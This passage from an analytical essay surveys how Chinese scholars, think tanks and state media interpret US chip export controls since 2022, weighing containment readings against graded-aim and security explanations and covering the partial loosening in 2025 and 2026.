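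Other authors use equally strong language about a narrower target. Wang Wan, an economics professor at Peking University, writes in *美国对华发动"芯片战"与日本政企背离倾向* (2023), an article on the "chip war" and Japan, that the October rule was meant to completely block China's ability to make *advanced* semiconductors. BIS described its aim in similar terms, but the two disagree about the reason for it.

Even Chinese media sometimes describe the controls as limited in scope. In late 2024 an account on the news site Huanqiu called the latest controls "relatively focused", mainly on chips for advanced AI and the companies that make chipmaking equipment. It also said that China's semiconductor exports had risen by 21.4 percent in the first ten months of that year, to about 931 billion yuan. The account was written to show that the sanctions were failing, which was a reason to play them down. But if the controls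 were meant to stop the whole industry, the growth in exports suggests they were having little success.

### Subsidies and allies

Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, bases the case on much more than export controls. In *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* ("US chip containment against China from a geo-technological perspective"), Zhao (2023) argues that Washington is trying to slow China's chip industry and widen the gap between the two countries. He says it is doing this through what international relations scholars call internal balancing, which means building up one's own strength against a rival, and external balancing, which means adding the strength of allies.

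The main domestic measure is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for American chip research and manufacturing. Its "guardrails" restrict what subsidised companies may do in China. Zhao groups the act with export controls and investment screening. The United States had added more than 200 Chinese companies and research institutes to the Entity List since January 2021. Chinese buyers accounted for 4 percent of acquisitions in the United States but 15 percent of the cases that the government's foreign investment committee reviewed.

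Zhao describes a many-layered "chip alliance" abroad that includes the Chip 4 group (the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan), the Quad with Japan, India and Australia, and a trade and technology council with the European Union. The United States uses these bodies to try to align its partners' export controls and investment rules and to persuade their companies to build factories outside China. Zhao notes that Japan's controls of July 2023 covered 23 kinds of products and might affect Chinese production of ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. If so, American pressure on allies was producing broader restrictions than the American rule itself.

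Subsidies are weaker evidence of containment than the guardrails. A new factory in Arizona takes nothing away from China, and Zhao himself reports that American officials had another reason to build it. They worried that the United States depended on Taiwan for 90 percent of its advanced chips and could not produce its own military equipment without them. Any government with that worry might subsidise factories. The guardrails are harder to explain that way, because they directly discourage companies from investing in China.

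Zhao can treat all of these as one policy because of how this literature usually defines strategy. In *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (2024), an article on Biden's technology strategy, Liu Jin of Nankai University defines a technology strategy as all the measures a government takes to develop and use science for the national interest. Liu takes the definition from a 2023 article by Long Chunsheng and Yuan Zheng in *American Studies*, the journal of CASS's Institute of American Studies. The definition is reasonable, but it assumes the measures are coordinated, when the Commerce Department, Congress and the Dutch government may each have wanted something different.

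Researchers elsewhere also emphasise allies. Tang Xinhua (2023) of Tsinghua argues in *联盟与枢纽* ("Alliances and hubs") that "economic security", as Washington and its partners use the phrase, is mainly a way to weaken other countries' technological and economic ties with China. In September 2025, Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, called the competition an "ecosystem war" in which the United States is trying to lead an AI ecosystem without China. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) quote the remark in *Semiconductors*, a survey of Chinese writing for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne.

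Qin Yubin and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan (2023) offer an answer to the objection that Washington left mature chips alone. Their paper, *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争* ("The Biden administration's technological geopolitics towards China"), describes a policy of "high-end blockade, low-end substitution", in which the United States denies China the best technology and encourages other Asian countries to replace China in ordinary manufacturing. They argue that the two measures together would break the momentum of China's rise. On this account, the free trade in mature chips is not a sign of restraint, because Washington is using a different tool for that part of the economy. They add that China's neighbours have limited capacity to take over its production, so the substitution may have little effect.

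Zhao, Tang, and Qin and Jiang all acknowledge the same Ministry of Education grant, for a project on American technology competition with China. Such funding is normal, but it means their agreement counts for less than agreement among three unconnected groups would.

### The controls as a strategy of war

Cai Cuihong, also a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, and Wang Biye, a master's student at the university, go further and compare American policy to warfare. Their 2025 paper, *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* ("Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China"), starts from power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising country approaches the strength of the dominant one. The dominant country may attack first to preserve its position, in what scholars call preventive war.

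Cai and Wang's figures show China gaining rapidly on the United States. China's economy grew from about 40 percent of America's in 2010 to 64 percent in 2023. Over those years, annual patent applications rose from 391,000 to 1.68 million in China, and from 490,000 to 598,000 in the United States. Cai and Wang conclude that fear of losing its hegemony led Washington to adopt preventive measures centred on technology.

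They then take four strategies from books on military coercion by the political scientist Robert Pape and the economist Thomas Schelling, and find an equivalent for each in technology policy. They leave out two others, killing the enemy's leaders and spreading terror, which they consider rarely relevant.

| Strategy | In war | In technology policy, according to Cai and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Wear down the enemy's resources | Limits on investment, visas and scientific exchange |
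| Punishment | Inflict pain to weaken the will to fight | Bans on Chinese telecoms companies and equipment in the US market |
| Denial | Destroy the ability to attack | Export controls, including those on chips |
| Risk | Threaten an escalation that nobody can fully control | Technology alliances that isolate China |

The scheme helps separate measures that people often lump together. Chip controls fall only under denial, so a reader who accepts the whole analogy still has to judge them separately from the ban on Huawei's telecoms equipment.

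The analogy with war also creates a problem for the containment argument. In war, denial is directed at the enemy's fighting power, and keeping chips from an army is a plain example, so Washington could accept the term "denial" without embarrassment. Cai and Wang reach containment by replacing fighting power with the power to innovate. They write that export controls directly weaken China's capacity for technological innovation, which may well be true, but the analogy doesn't establish it.

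A case from May 2024 is stronger evidence for the containment argument. After Huawei launched the MateBook X Pro, a laptop with an Intel processor that could run AI programs, Washington revoked the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm had been selling chips to Huawei. A laptop for office workers is far removed from military uses such as hypersonic missiles. But these were special licences for one company that had been on the Entity List since 2019, so the case is better evidence of American policy on Huawei than of the chip rules that apply to everybody.

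Power transition theory explains why a dominant country might want to hold back a rival, but it also has the weakness that it would explain a short list of controls and a total embargo equally well. Cai and Wang did make one testable forecast, that Trump's second term would bring tighter export controls. They were about half right, because Washington has since restricted remote access but permitted sales of the H200.

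Liu Shengxiang and Li Yunpeng of Shanghai International Studies University allow for more variation in US policy. In *制裁、脱钩与极限施压* ("Sanctions, decoupling and maximum pressure") (2023), they describe a policy on the edge of a cold war, with high-tech decoupling at its core, and agree that its purpose is to contain China's development. But they also say the policy has boundaries and swings back and forth, partly with the personalities of the officials in charge and the positions of third countries.

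### The comparison with Japan

Japan is the favourite historical example in this literature because it was an American ally. In the early 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of a computer. Washington responded in 1986 with a trade agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese chips and aimed to increase foreign companies' sales in Japan. In 1987 it imposed tariffs on some Japanese goods because it thought Japan was breaking the agreement.

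The argument is that the United States acted against Japan's chip industry even though Japan hosted US military bases, so it doesn't need a military reason to attack a rival's chip industry. *日美半导体摩擦与中美半导体摩擦对比和启示* (2024), which compares the US disputes with Japan and China, finds that both had the same root cause, which was that the United States wanted to keep its global lead in the economy and technology. The paper lists international blocs, ideology and military strength as additional factors in China's case.

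Zhang and Tang describe how the United States helped its own chip industry and Japan's competitors. It created SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip companies, and changed its tax and antitrust laws to encourage investment and joint research. It also relaxed technology controls on South Korea and let Korean companies buy licences for an American 64-kilobit memory design and an Intel processor. American chip designers also began sending their manufacturing to Taiwan. These moves abroad somewhat resemble present efforts to build up chip production in India and Malaysia.

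The Japanese case shows that the United States will defend a commercial lead against an ally, but it used much milder methods against Japan than it has against China. Washington wanted Japan to charge more for its chips and buy more American ones. It did not cut Japanese companies off from advanced chips or the machines to make them, as it has done to China. The most obvious explanation for the difference is security, which a purely commercial account leaves out.

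Xiao Junpeng of China Foreign Affairs University and Zhang Ting of CICIR see another difference between the current controls and earlier US action against Japan. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, their January 2025 article argues that chip companies lobbied the American government to act against Japan, but that the government now takes the lead and makes companies give up business in China to maintain technological hegemony and protect national sovereignty.

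Zhao cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American firms would lose 18 percentage points of global market share and 37 percent of their revenue under a complete ban on chip sales to Chinese customers. A protectionist government does not usually take away its own industry's best customers, so Xiao and Zhang's observation counts against the common suspicion that the controls are a trade measure in disguise. It doesn't settle much else, because a government that sincerely wanted to keep chips from a foreign army would also have to overrule its companies.

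### American anxiety and domestic politics

Shen and Mo give a partly psychological explanation for why Washington keeps adding restrictions that hurt its own companies. They argue that the United States has no single tool that can stop China's technological rise, and that advanced chips are one of the few areas where it can still do visible damage. Each new ban therefore, in their view, eases American policymakers' anxiety and makes them feel a little smug. The effect wears off, and new worries build up until they lead to another ban.

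The idea of American technology anxiety is older than the chip rules. Huang Zhaolong (2022), in *特朗普政府时期美国科技战略解析* ("US technology strategy under the Trump administration"), quotes General Joseph Dunford, then America's top military officer, saying in 2019 that the country faced a new Sputnik moment, a reference to the shock of the Soviet satellite launch in 1957. Dunford was speaking at a ceremony for the US Space Command, so his remark is better evidence of general worry about China than of worry about chips. In an October 2023 commentary for Huanqiu, *Is the US Likely To Revise Its Chip Blockade on China?*, Song Wenlong blamed "strategic anxiety" for an excessive chip policy. A writer for a Shenzhen electronics industry association used the same phrase in 2025.

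Shen and Mo predicted repeated rounds of restrictions, which came in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. But so did anyone who expected Nvidia to design chips just below the limits and BIS to respond. Telling the two explanations apart would require a measure of anxiety that doesn't depend on the bans, and signs that officials relaxed after each one, but none of these authors provides either.

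Huawei's 7-nanometre phone may have made the 2023 round of controls stricter, but it cannot have started the process. The newspaper reports that Zhao cites had described plans for tighter rules in June and mentioned gaps in the existing ones. Huawei released the phone in late August, which alarmed Washington, and BIS tightened the rules in October.

Shen and Mo also expected the Biden administration to use damage to a strategic rival as political leverage in the November 2022 midterms and the 2024 presidential election. They wrote that officials under pressure want to show voters that "something has already been done". They also thought the technical complexity of chips helped a small group of politicians control the discussion.

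The dates give only modest support to an electoral explanation. BIS issued the first package a month before the midterms, which fits. The second came in a year without national elections, and the third came in December 2024, a month after voters elected Trump. Competition between the parties to look tough on China could still matter at any time of year, but that claim is vaguer and much harder to test.

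Domestic politics explains the subsidies better. Zhang and Tang argue that Biden needed large investments to announce and used CHIPS Act money to win support from business and labour. American chip companies spent about $18 million on lobbying in 2021, and Intel alone employed 39 lobbyists in 2022. This explanation has little bearing on the export controls, which the same companies mostly lobbied against.

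The anxiety explanation fits badly with the rest of the containment case. Zhao and the CASS economists describe a deliberate policy coordinated across many agencies and several countries, while Shen and Mo describe officials who add restrictions "compulsively" and exaggerate what chips can achieve. A government that generally wants to hold China back could still choose its measures in a panic. But the more those measures result from panic, the less one can infer about their purpose from their pattern.

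### What the authors cite as proof of intent

Sullivan's September 2022 speech is the best evidence in this literature. Zhao treats it as a major shift in American thinking, and Zhang and Tang say that Washington quickly put its idea into export policy. They are right about the connection, which BIS itself made in Kendler's October 2022 briefing. Neither paper cites that briefing, though it would have been stronger support than most of what they do cite.

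Zhang and Tang come closest to reading the rule itself. Cai and Wang cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the view that American security depends on technological leadership, but their passage on export controls doesn't discuss the October 2022 rule. Zhao relies on newspapers and think tanks to describe the rule, which leads to at least one error. BIS required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence only for help with advanced chips or with factories that might make them, but Zhao writes that the rule forbade them to give China's chip industry any support.

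Zhao's conclusion also goes beyond his evidence. In the abstract, he says that the United States wants to widen its lead and slow China's chip industry, which is close to what Sullivan said. By the end, he says the deeper goal is the industry's "stagnation or even regression" (停滞乃至退化), but he gives no source for this. CSIS's study of China's chip strategy, which he cites elsewhere, did find something like regression in the most advanced production, but Zhao extends the idea to the whole industry.

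Chinese assessments support parts of this case with foreign commentary. Zhao cites Gregory Allen of CSIS, who judged that the rule was an attempt to freeze China's own chip development. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who directs a think tank in Brussels, argues that Washington had abandoned its sliding scale and suspects that it also wanted Europe's advantage in lithography. The Peking University abridgement of Harithas and Schumacher presents another American account, in which the layered controls were designed to trap China in a technological dead end.

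American analysts are reasonable sources on American policy, since they know the rules well and have no obvious reason to make their own government look worse. But they are interpreting the published record, and a Chinese professor who cites their interpretation adds no independent evidence for it. When the same conclusion appears in Washington, Beijing and Shanghai, all three versions may come from a single CSIS analysis.

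### Chinese military use of AI chips

The American justification is mostly about China's armed forces, yet its critics say very little about what those forces do with AI chips. Zhao discusses the American military's need for chips, including those in the F-35 fighter, but not the Chinese military's use of them. Zhang and Tang mention that the United States has long given military reasons for controlling chips, without asking whether those reasons are good ones in China's case.

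Cai and Wang come nearest. They write that China has made breakthroughs in hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare and AI battlefield management systems, and that it is gradually becoming able to counter American joint operations. They also acknowledge that military-civil fusion has made Americans wary of dual-use technology. But they say the United States is responding to preserve its global military hegemony, whereas BIS would describe much the same facts as a threat to American security. Cai and Wang don't discuss which chips these systems need or where the People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets them, though this might help to decide between the two descriptions.

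Zhao concludes by recommending a more self-reliant chip industry to support China's economic, technological and military security. This is a small concession, because if a domestic chip industry would strengthen China's military, it is hard to say that a foreign government has no military reason to restrict it.

One Chinese scholar, Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, challenged the military argument directly when writing about Nvidia's H20 in 2025. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, Zhang considered the case for a military danger weak because foreign experts believe that the PLA deliberately avoids foreign chips as too risky. This objection is less effective against the fear that engineers will use Nvidia processors in a data centre to design missiles or train military software, since the army need not own the chips or the building. It would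 be serious if the fear were about processors inside the missiles themselves.

The silence may have an innocent explanation. Most of these authors specialise in American foreign policy or industrial economics, and information about PLA procurement is hard to obtain and probably dangerous to publish. The argument is still incomplete, because anyone claiming that military concerns cannot account for the rules has to establish what those concerns are and how far they would reach.

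In *美國科技制裁對中國軍事發展的影響* ("The effect of US technology sanctions on China's military development"), Hsieh and Chai of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a government-backed think tank in Taipei, connect the controls to the PLA's plans for using AI in warfare. They write that Washington strictly limits selected technologies but still allows trade in less advanced ones. They also call the whole policy a containment strategy (遏制戰略), and apparently see no contradiction between the two.

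## Analysts who saw graded or limited aims

Some Chinese analysts think that Washington's aims, or at least its methods, are limited. The clearest example is *美国对华"芯片战"或进入长期相持状态* ("America's 'chip war' on China may be entering a long stalemate"), a *Global Times* column by Li Zheng (2023), then assistant director of CICIR's Institute of American Studies. Li argued that chips were an important part of American technology competition with China but not its core aim.

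Li's article began with three American moves in December 2023. Raimondo promised the strongest possible response to Chinese breakthroughs in chipmaking. The Commerce Department announced a survey of US dependence on China's less advanced chips. President Biden signed the annual defence act, which, according to Li, gave defence suppliers five years to stop buying chips from certain Chinese companies. Congress had actually passed that clause a year earlier. Li concluded that American "suppression" (打压) would intensify as Chinese chips improved. But he disagrees with the containment school about how much Washington wants to achieve in this industry and what it is willing to sacrifice.

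### Li Zheng's three points

Li first argues that Washington does not see chips as the center of its contest with China. Some analysts do, because AI, servers and electric cars all depend on chips, but he reasons that Washington would have acted more drastically if it shared their view. Instead, each new package of controls came with long transition periods and exemptions, unlike the across-the-board restrictions he sees in investment and frontier technology. He infers that the Biden administration was competing with China's whole system and did not want a costly, radical move in chips.

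The controls do include exemptions, such as those for foreign-owned factories and weaker data-centre chips. Long transition periods are harder to find, since the October 2022 package took full effect within two weeks. The five years given to defence suppliers is long, but that clause limits what Americans buy from China and has little bearing on what they may sell. The contrast with investment is also questionable. Biden's August 2023 order restricted American investment in only three fields (semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information, and AI), and Liu Jin of Nankai University cites it as an example of selectivity.

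Even if Li is right about the gradual approach, the US government may have chosen it to avoid harming American companies, while still badly wanting to cripple China's chip industry.

Li also argues that Washington paces its controls to Chinese progress. He compares this to the American military's idea of a "pacing challenge", a rival whose advances set how fast the United States must improve. In his account, officials would rather not overreact, but the American press judges the whole China strategy by the results on chips, and politicians demand that the government "patch the loopholes". Each Chinese breakthrough therefore brings a matching restriction, which raises the cost of the next one.

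Li's example is the October 2023 revision, which he calls a response to American companies that customised chips to get round the rules. That suggests BIS was responding to Nvidia more than to China's progress. The December 2024 package, issued a year after he wrote, is a better example, because BIS restricted grades of high-bandwidth memory that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. But setting limits according to China's progress rather than a military task is a sign of containment, so Li's second point partly withdraws the concession in his first, although raising a rival's research costs is a more modest goal than stopping its research.

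Li's third point concerns American dependence on China. He distinguishes replacement (替代), the ability to do without Chinese chip suppliers in an extreme situation, from resilience (韧性), a supply chain that keeps working. He thinks Washington wants both but puts resilience first, because the recent global chip shortage showed how fragile the supply chain was and because American companies need Chinese customers. He also points to the new defence act, in which Congress, under pressure from business and members of both parties, dropped the harshest supply-chain reviews and gave priority to keeping CHIPS Act factory construction on schedule. Li expects replacement to stay concentrated in defence and other sensitive fields.

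This is evidence against the idea that the United States was trying to cut every tie with China's chip industry as fast as possible, but it does not explain why BIS blocks sales of advanced processors to China.

Li expected a long stalemate (相持). Mao used the same term for the middle stage of a protracted war, after the weaker side has stopped retreating and before it counterattacks. Li does not mention Mao, but many of his readers would know the term and that the weaker side is supposed to win. He thought Chinese progress was gradually making Washington accept a stalemate, which would let China balance its resources across all the fields where it competes with the United States.

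Publishing this was probably less risky for Li than it might seem, because in the same article he told a patriotic newspaper's readers that Chinese engineers were wearing the Americans down. He also does not speak for CICIR, whose researchers made harsher statements in 2025.

### Liu Jin's ladder

Liu's 2024 paper in CICIR's journal describes American technology strategy as "laddered" (梯次化), with strong measures at some levels and weak ones at others. According to the paper, Trump's first administration pursued full technological decoupling, and Biden's replaced it with a more precise version. The Biden administration ranked its goals, putting strengthening the United States ahead of weakening China, and it also ranked its allies. It treated each technology according to who was ahead in it.

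| Who is ahead | American response, according to Liu | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, clearly | Protect the lead | Chip design and chipmaking equipment |
| The United States, but China is closing the gap | Work with allies to shut China out | 5G and quantum communications |
| China | Catch up | Electric-car batteries |

Liu also sorts the policy tools. Some fund American research and factories, others set up offices and standards, and the harshest, including export controls, hold back Chinese technology. Washington uses the harshest tools on technologies that directly affect its security. For other technologies, Liu thinks it prefers milder pressure and sometimes even limited cooperation.

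That is a real departure from total containment, but Liu argues that Washington was selective largely because it had no workable alternative. In Liu's account, new technologies appear too quickly for officials to police them all. No country can remove China from global production by itself, and Chinese companies had found other ways to make chips below 14 nanometres. American technology companies also want Chinese sales, and factories that move home face high wages.

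Liu quotes Sullivan as saying that the United States should worry less about slowing China down and more about running faster. Liu also cites a 2019 essay by Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, later Biden's coordinator for Asia, which favoured selective limits on technology with military uses and cooperation elsewhere. Liu takes these statements as signs that Biden's team preferred limited competition over key objectives. The evidence that the government formally ranked technologies is thinner. The rankings Liu sets out come from two American groups, the China Strategy Group and the Center for a New American Security. People from think tanks often join administrations, but their reports are proposals and do not prove that the government adopted the same rankings.

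Liu nevertheless calls the new strategy 更具迷惑性和危险性, "more deceptive and more dangerous", because it looks reasonable and seems to reduce the pressure on China, while allowing the United States to keep that pressure up for longer, at lower cost and with more help from allies. (The journal's English abstract has "confusing", which loses the sense of misleading people.) Liu's paper describes the limits of American policy in the most detail, but it takes its view of the policy's purpose, summed up as greater strength, lower cost and a longer timescale, from a 2022 article by Shen and Mo, two of the earliest writers to call the policy containment.

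Liu's charge that the narrow scope is dangerous is easier to defend than the charge that it is deceptive. A less burdensome policy can last longer, and allies who would refuse an embargo might accept a short list of restrictions. But deception requires a hidden aim, and Sullivan had said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead. Liu cites no document showing that officials chose a narrow scope to mislead anyone.

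Liu also says that the "small yard" of restricted technologies keeps growing. The best example is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, which the company had to withdraw from the Chinese market after the 2023 revision. BIS expected the new rules to bring at least 1,600 more licence applications a year, a large number for controls that were meant to be narrow. Liu also claims that energy and natural resources had come under strict control, but the examples just before that claim are American subsidies for hydrogen hubs and a chip company, and subsidising hydrogen plants in the United States does not restrict anything in China.

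This warning is in some tension with Liu's forecast. Liu expects the strategy to fall short because American power has declined, the costs exceed the benefits, and the restrictions have pushed China to innovate. The strategy could still do serious damage without achieving its goal, and Liu expects China's access to key technologies to remain blocked. But readers who accept the forecast have less reason to think the graded approach is more dangerous than the cruder one it replaced.

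### From full decoupling to a small yard

*U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures* (Gu and Liu, 2022), an earlier paper, makes the same comparison between Trump and Biden in calmer language. Gu and Liu say that policy moved from "full decoupling" under Trump to "small yard, high fence" under Biden. Gu Xueming and Liu Yiming published the Chinese original in the trade journal *Intertrade* on 17 November 2022, six weeks after the first package of chip controls. CSIS, which translated the paper, introduces them only as a pair of Chinese economists.

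They analyse American policy in terms of "technology power", which has three parts. Technological power comes from being ahead in important technologies. Institutional power comes from writing the standards and trade rules that other countries follow. Interpretative power is the ability to make one's conduct look legitimate, for instance by presenting a restriction as a defence of fair trade. The parts support one another, but technology is the foundation because a country with no technology to sell has trouble setting standards for others.

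Gu and Liu call export controls "defensive" policies in the contest over technological power, and subsidies "offensive" ones. The defensive policies are meant to slow the spread of technology and make innovation more expensive for China, while the offensive ones build up American industry. The CHIPS Act combined the two by barring subsidised companies for ten years from major deals that would improve China's chip manufacturing. Gu and Liu conclude that Washington wanted to make sure it stayed ahead of China in technological power.

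That aim is narrower than stopping China's economic rise, but it is not military. Their account is closer to Sullivan's speech than to BIS's statements about weapons. The account draws more on tariffs, investment screening and the CHIPS Act than on the technical content of the October rule, so it is better evidence of how they saw the general direction of US policy than of how they read the chip controls.

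Chinese writers disagree about when US policy became more selective. Gu and Liu, like Liu Jin, attribute the change to Biden. An undated summary from the research institute QIIA describes a shift from a "comprehensive blockade" of Chinese semiconductors to a "precise blockade", but links it to the Trump administration's decision in 2019 to put Huawei on the Entity List. If the shift began under Trump, the moderation of Biden's advisers explains less of it than Liu Jin suggests.

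### Why a narrow rule can still be hostile

Gu and Liu take their definition of the small yard from Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy. A technology belongs inside if it is closely related to the military, China is relatively short of it, and the United States is at the cutting edge. Only the first condition concerns military use. A component that Chinese missiles need would therefore fall outside the yard if Chinese factories already made it well. If China could not make a component, it would be a candidate for restriction once someone found a military use for it, even if it also had many civilian uses.

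The "small yard" of restricted technologies is small because it is limited to the things China would find hardest to replace. Those criteria would suit a purely military aim just as well, so the motive cannot be inferred from them. But they explain why Chinese authors can accept that the list is short and still not find it reassuring.

Xi Weijian, who teaches at the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, lists almost the same conditions in *美打造"小院高墙"是注定徒劳的政治短视行为* ("America's 'small yard, high fence' is short-sighted and doomed to fail"), published in September 2023. He calls the policy "acupuncture-style" and "minimally invasive" suppression, terms that suggest narrow, carefully chosen targets. He treats it as an improved version of decoupling.

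The comparison would fit almost any short list, whatever its purpose. But Li and Liu Jin both say that cost is part of why the United States holds back, and this offers a way to test the idea behind the comparison. If they are right, restrictions should spread as they become less costly to the United States, for example once American buyers have other sources of mature chips. If Washington still didn't restrict trade in those chips, cost would be a poor explanation for its restraint.

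### What Tsinghua scholars wrote about intent

Scholars at Tsinghua differ on American intent. Tang Xinhua's account of "economic security" treats containment as the aim. Tang adds that Washington wants to turn the network of high-technology suppliers into a hierarchy with new hubs, which would give the US a lasting advantage over China.

Yan Xuetong, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, rejects the description of US policy as simple decoupling but sees its purpose as hostile. According to a paraphrase of his *China Daily* interview in *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy* (Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023), the policy seems designed to curb China's high-tech projects, stifle its technological progress and disrupt international research. Yan therefore differs from the total containment view on method, since the United States can pursue these aims while still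 buying Chinese goods such as furniture.

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua professor and vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, appears in Caixin's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era Is a Bet on Disruptive Innovation* (2025). The article describes American measures as an attempt to curb China's progress in semiconductors and places the race to dominate AI at the center of the conflict. Like Li, it treats chips as a means to a larger end. Li uses this idea to explain why Washington might stop short of drastic action on chips, but it could equally explain why Washington would never give up the controls, since losing the chip contest might mean losing the AI contest.

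*美国战略探析与中美关系前景展望* ("American strategy and the prospects for China–US relations", 2024), a collection of essays in the journal *International Economic Review*, contains the most generous reading. The order of the contributors' names indicates that Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's CISS, wrote the relevant part, which describes three Americas named after Clinton, Trump and Sullivan. Clinton's America wanted open markets, while Trump's combined economic nationalism with isolationism and was moving towards large-scale decoupling. Sullivan's kept some of that nationalism but wanted to work with allies and maintain a stable strategic competition with China.

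Da treats official American statements as evidence. He quotes the April 2023 speech in which Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, promised narrow measures with clear aims and said a full separation of the two economies would be disastrous. He writes that such ideas guided the Biden administration, which suppressed and competed with China but kept the relationship basically stable and avoided complete decoupling. Shen and Mo would probably have read the speech as an attempt to hide broader aims.

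Sullivan wanted industrial policy in fields that were fundamental to growth and strategically important to national security. Da objects that American officials defined those fields vaguely and kept changing them. Even well-meant limits are of little use to a Chinese company that cannot predict what they will cover next year. The objection does not assume American bad faith, so an American official could accept it without admitting to containment.

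Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has written about American intent more often, mainly in essays on AI governance. Xiao (2025), in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, says that Washington expanded its concept of national security and tightened export controls to protect a technological edge "in the name of national security", a phrase that suggests a pretext. Xiao also reports the stronger accusation that the United States is deliberately hindering China's development to preserve its hegemony, but attributes it to China rather than making it directly.

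*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also reports the containment view without endorsing it. The essay says that China "widely perceives" an exclusive American-led system and believes that an intent to contain it lies behind the language of security, while Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a potential systemic challenge. Xiao then cites the political theorist John Herz's "security dilemma", in which states that act out of fear make each other less safe. Applied to chips, the theory allows that American officials may sincerely fear Chinese AI and still adopt controls that go much too far, a possibility that most of the containment literature leaves out.

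Xiao's later essays leave both possibilities open. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), Xiao asks how to stop security arguments "from becoming tools of exclusion", and does not settle whether American suspicions about how China obtains advanced AI are "fully substantiated". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) said that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while increasingly treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat and expanding export controls. All of these essays are in English, and Xiao wants the two governments to talk, which is a good reason not to accuse either of lying. The measured tone may therefore reflect the audience as much as Xiao's judgement.

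Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, says in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that competition over AI remained intense after Trump returned to office, but that both governments promised after the Busan meeting to continue cooperating on AI. This judgement about the room for cooperation is compatible with almost any view of the chip controls' purpose.

### Whether anyone accepts the security purpose

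Web searches by scholar's name and by topic found no Chinese analyst who accepts the American explanation at face value and treats the harm to civilian buyers as an unwanted side effect. The searches were not aimed at finding such analysts, so they could easily have missed one.

Even if no dissenting view appeared in print, that would not show that everyone agrees. An author who publicly defended the American rules would take a greater risk than Wu Zihao, whose essay disappeared although it only questioned China's progress. Analysts might still express such a view in internal reports or private conversations. The view might also be rare, because the scope of the rules and Sullivan's speech give even uncensored readers good reason to doubt it.

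In *美国关键和新兴技术出口管制政策走向研判与对策研究* ("The direction of US export controls on critical and emerging technologies, and countermeasures"), a 2024 paper on CSIS's policy proposals, Han Wenyan and Xiong Yonglan accept that Washington has a security motive, but not that this motive keeps its controls narrow. They write that the United States seeks a competitive advantage in technology to protect its national security and interests, a rationale much like the one in American export control law. They also describe American policy as the all-round containment of Chinese science and technology.

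In the 2025 essay on trust, Xiao goes further and treats some security restrictions as legitimate, calling red lines for national security "essential". Xiao asks both governments to define the sensitive areas in which they will not cooperate and then to resist expanding them, but does not say whether advanced AI chips would fall within the American red lines.

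## How analysts read the partial loosening of controls since 2025

The United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China in July 2025, and in January 2026 it opened the way to licences for the much stronger H200. The H200's processing score is more than three times the level at which BIS's strictest controls begin. Analysts who had called the rules containment now had to explain why a government trying to hold China back would allow sales of better chips.

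These sales are also hard to reconcile with the official American account. BIS said in 2022 that withholding advanced chips protected national security, but in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) it says that selling the H200 to approved Chinese customers will "strengthen national security". The approved customers include four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. Washington also charges for the exemption, although a fee does not make the chips less dangerous in military hands. According to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their China revenue when H20 sales resumed, and the figure for the H200 is 25 percent.

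### The repeal of the diffusion rule

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the AI diffusion rule. Within two days, CICIR's Institute of Technology and Cybersecurity (2025) published a commentary saying that American containment of Chinese AI had officially entered the "Trump 2.0 era".

The commentary sums up American strategy in two words. 开源 (*kāiyuán*), or opening up a source, refers to spreading American technology around the world, and 截流 (*jiéliú*), or cutting off a flow, refers to stopping the spread of Chinese AI. *Kāiyuán* is also the Chinese term for open-source software, and the newsletter Sinocism translates it that way, but the commentary uses the literal meaning. According to CICIR, the goal is a global AI ecosystem without China.

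In CICIR's account of the repeal, the Trump administration and companies such as Nvidia accepted that the rule might keep some technology from reaching China, but thought it would burden American firms, damage cooperation with allies and push some countries towards China. CICIR instead bases its argument that the US is pursuing containment on the three guidelines that BIS issued with the repeal. The first, as CICIR describes it, declared that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. CICIR concluded that controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen".

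The repeal is weak evidence of American intentions towards China, because the diffusion rule mainly concerned what other countries could buy, and dropping it left the existing controls on China in place. The Huawei guideline is better evidence for CICIR's view. BIS's legal argument was that Huawei had probably used American technology to develop the chips. But a warning to Huawei's customers in, say, Malaysia makes Huawei's chips harder to sell and does nothing to keep American processors away from the Chinese army.

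BIS soon softened its warning. China Daily's *Latest achievements of Chinese companies show US' tech curbs a futile proposition* (2025) compares the two versions, the second of which only "alerts industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. The state-run newspaper noted that the change followed trade talks in Geneva, but said the guidance was as discriminatory as before. Three days earlier, its editorial *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025) had presented the repeal as part of an effort to strengthen "long-term containment".

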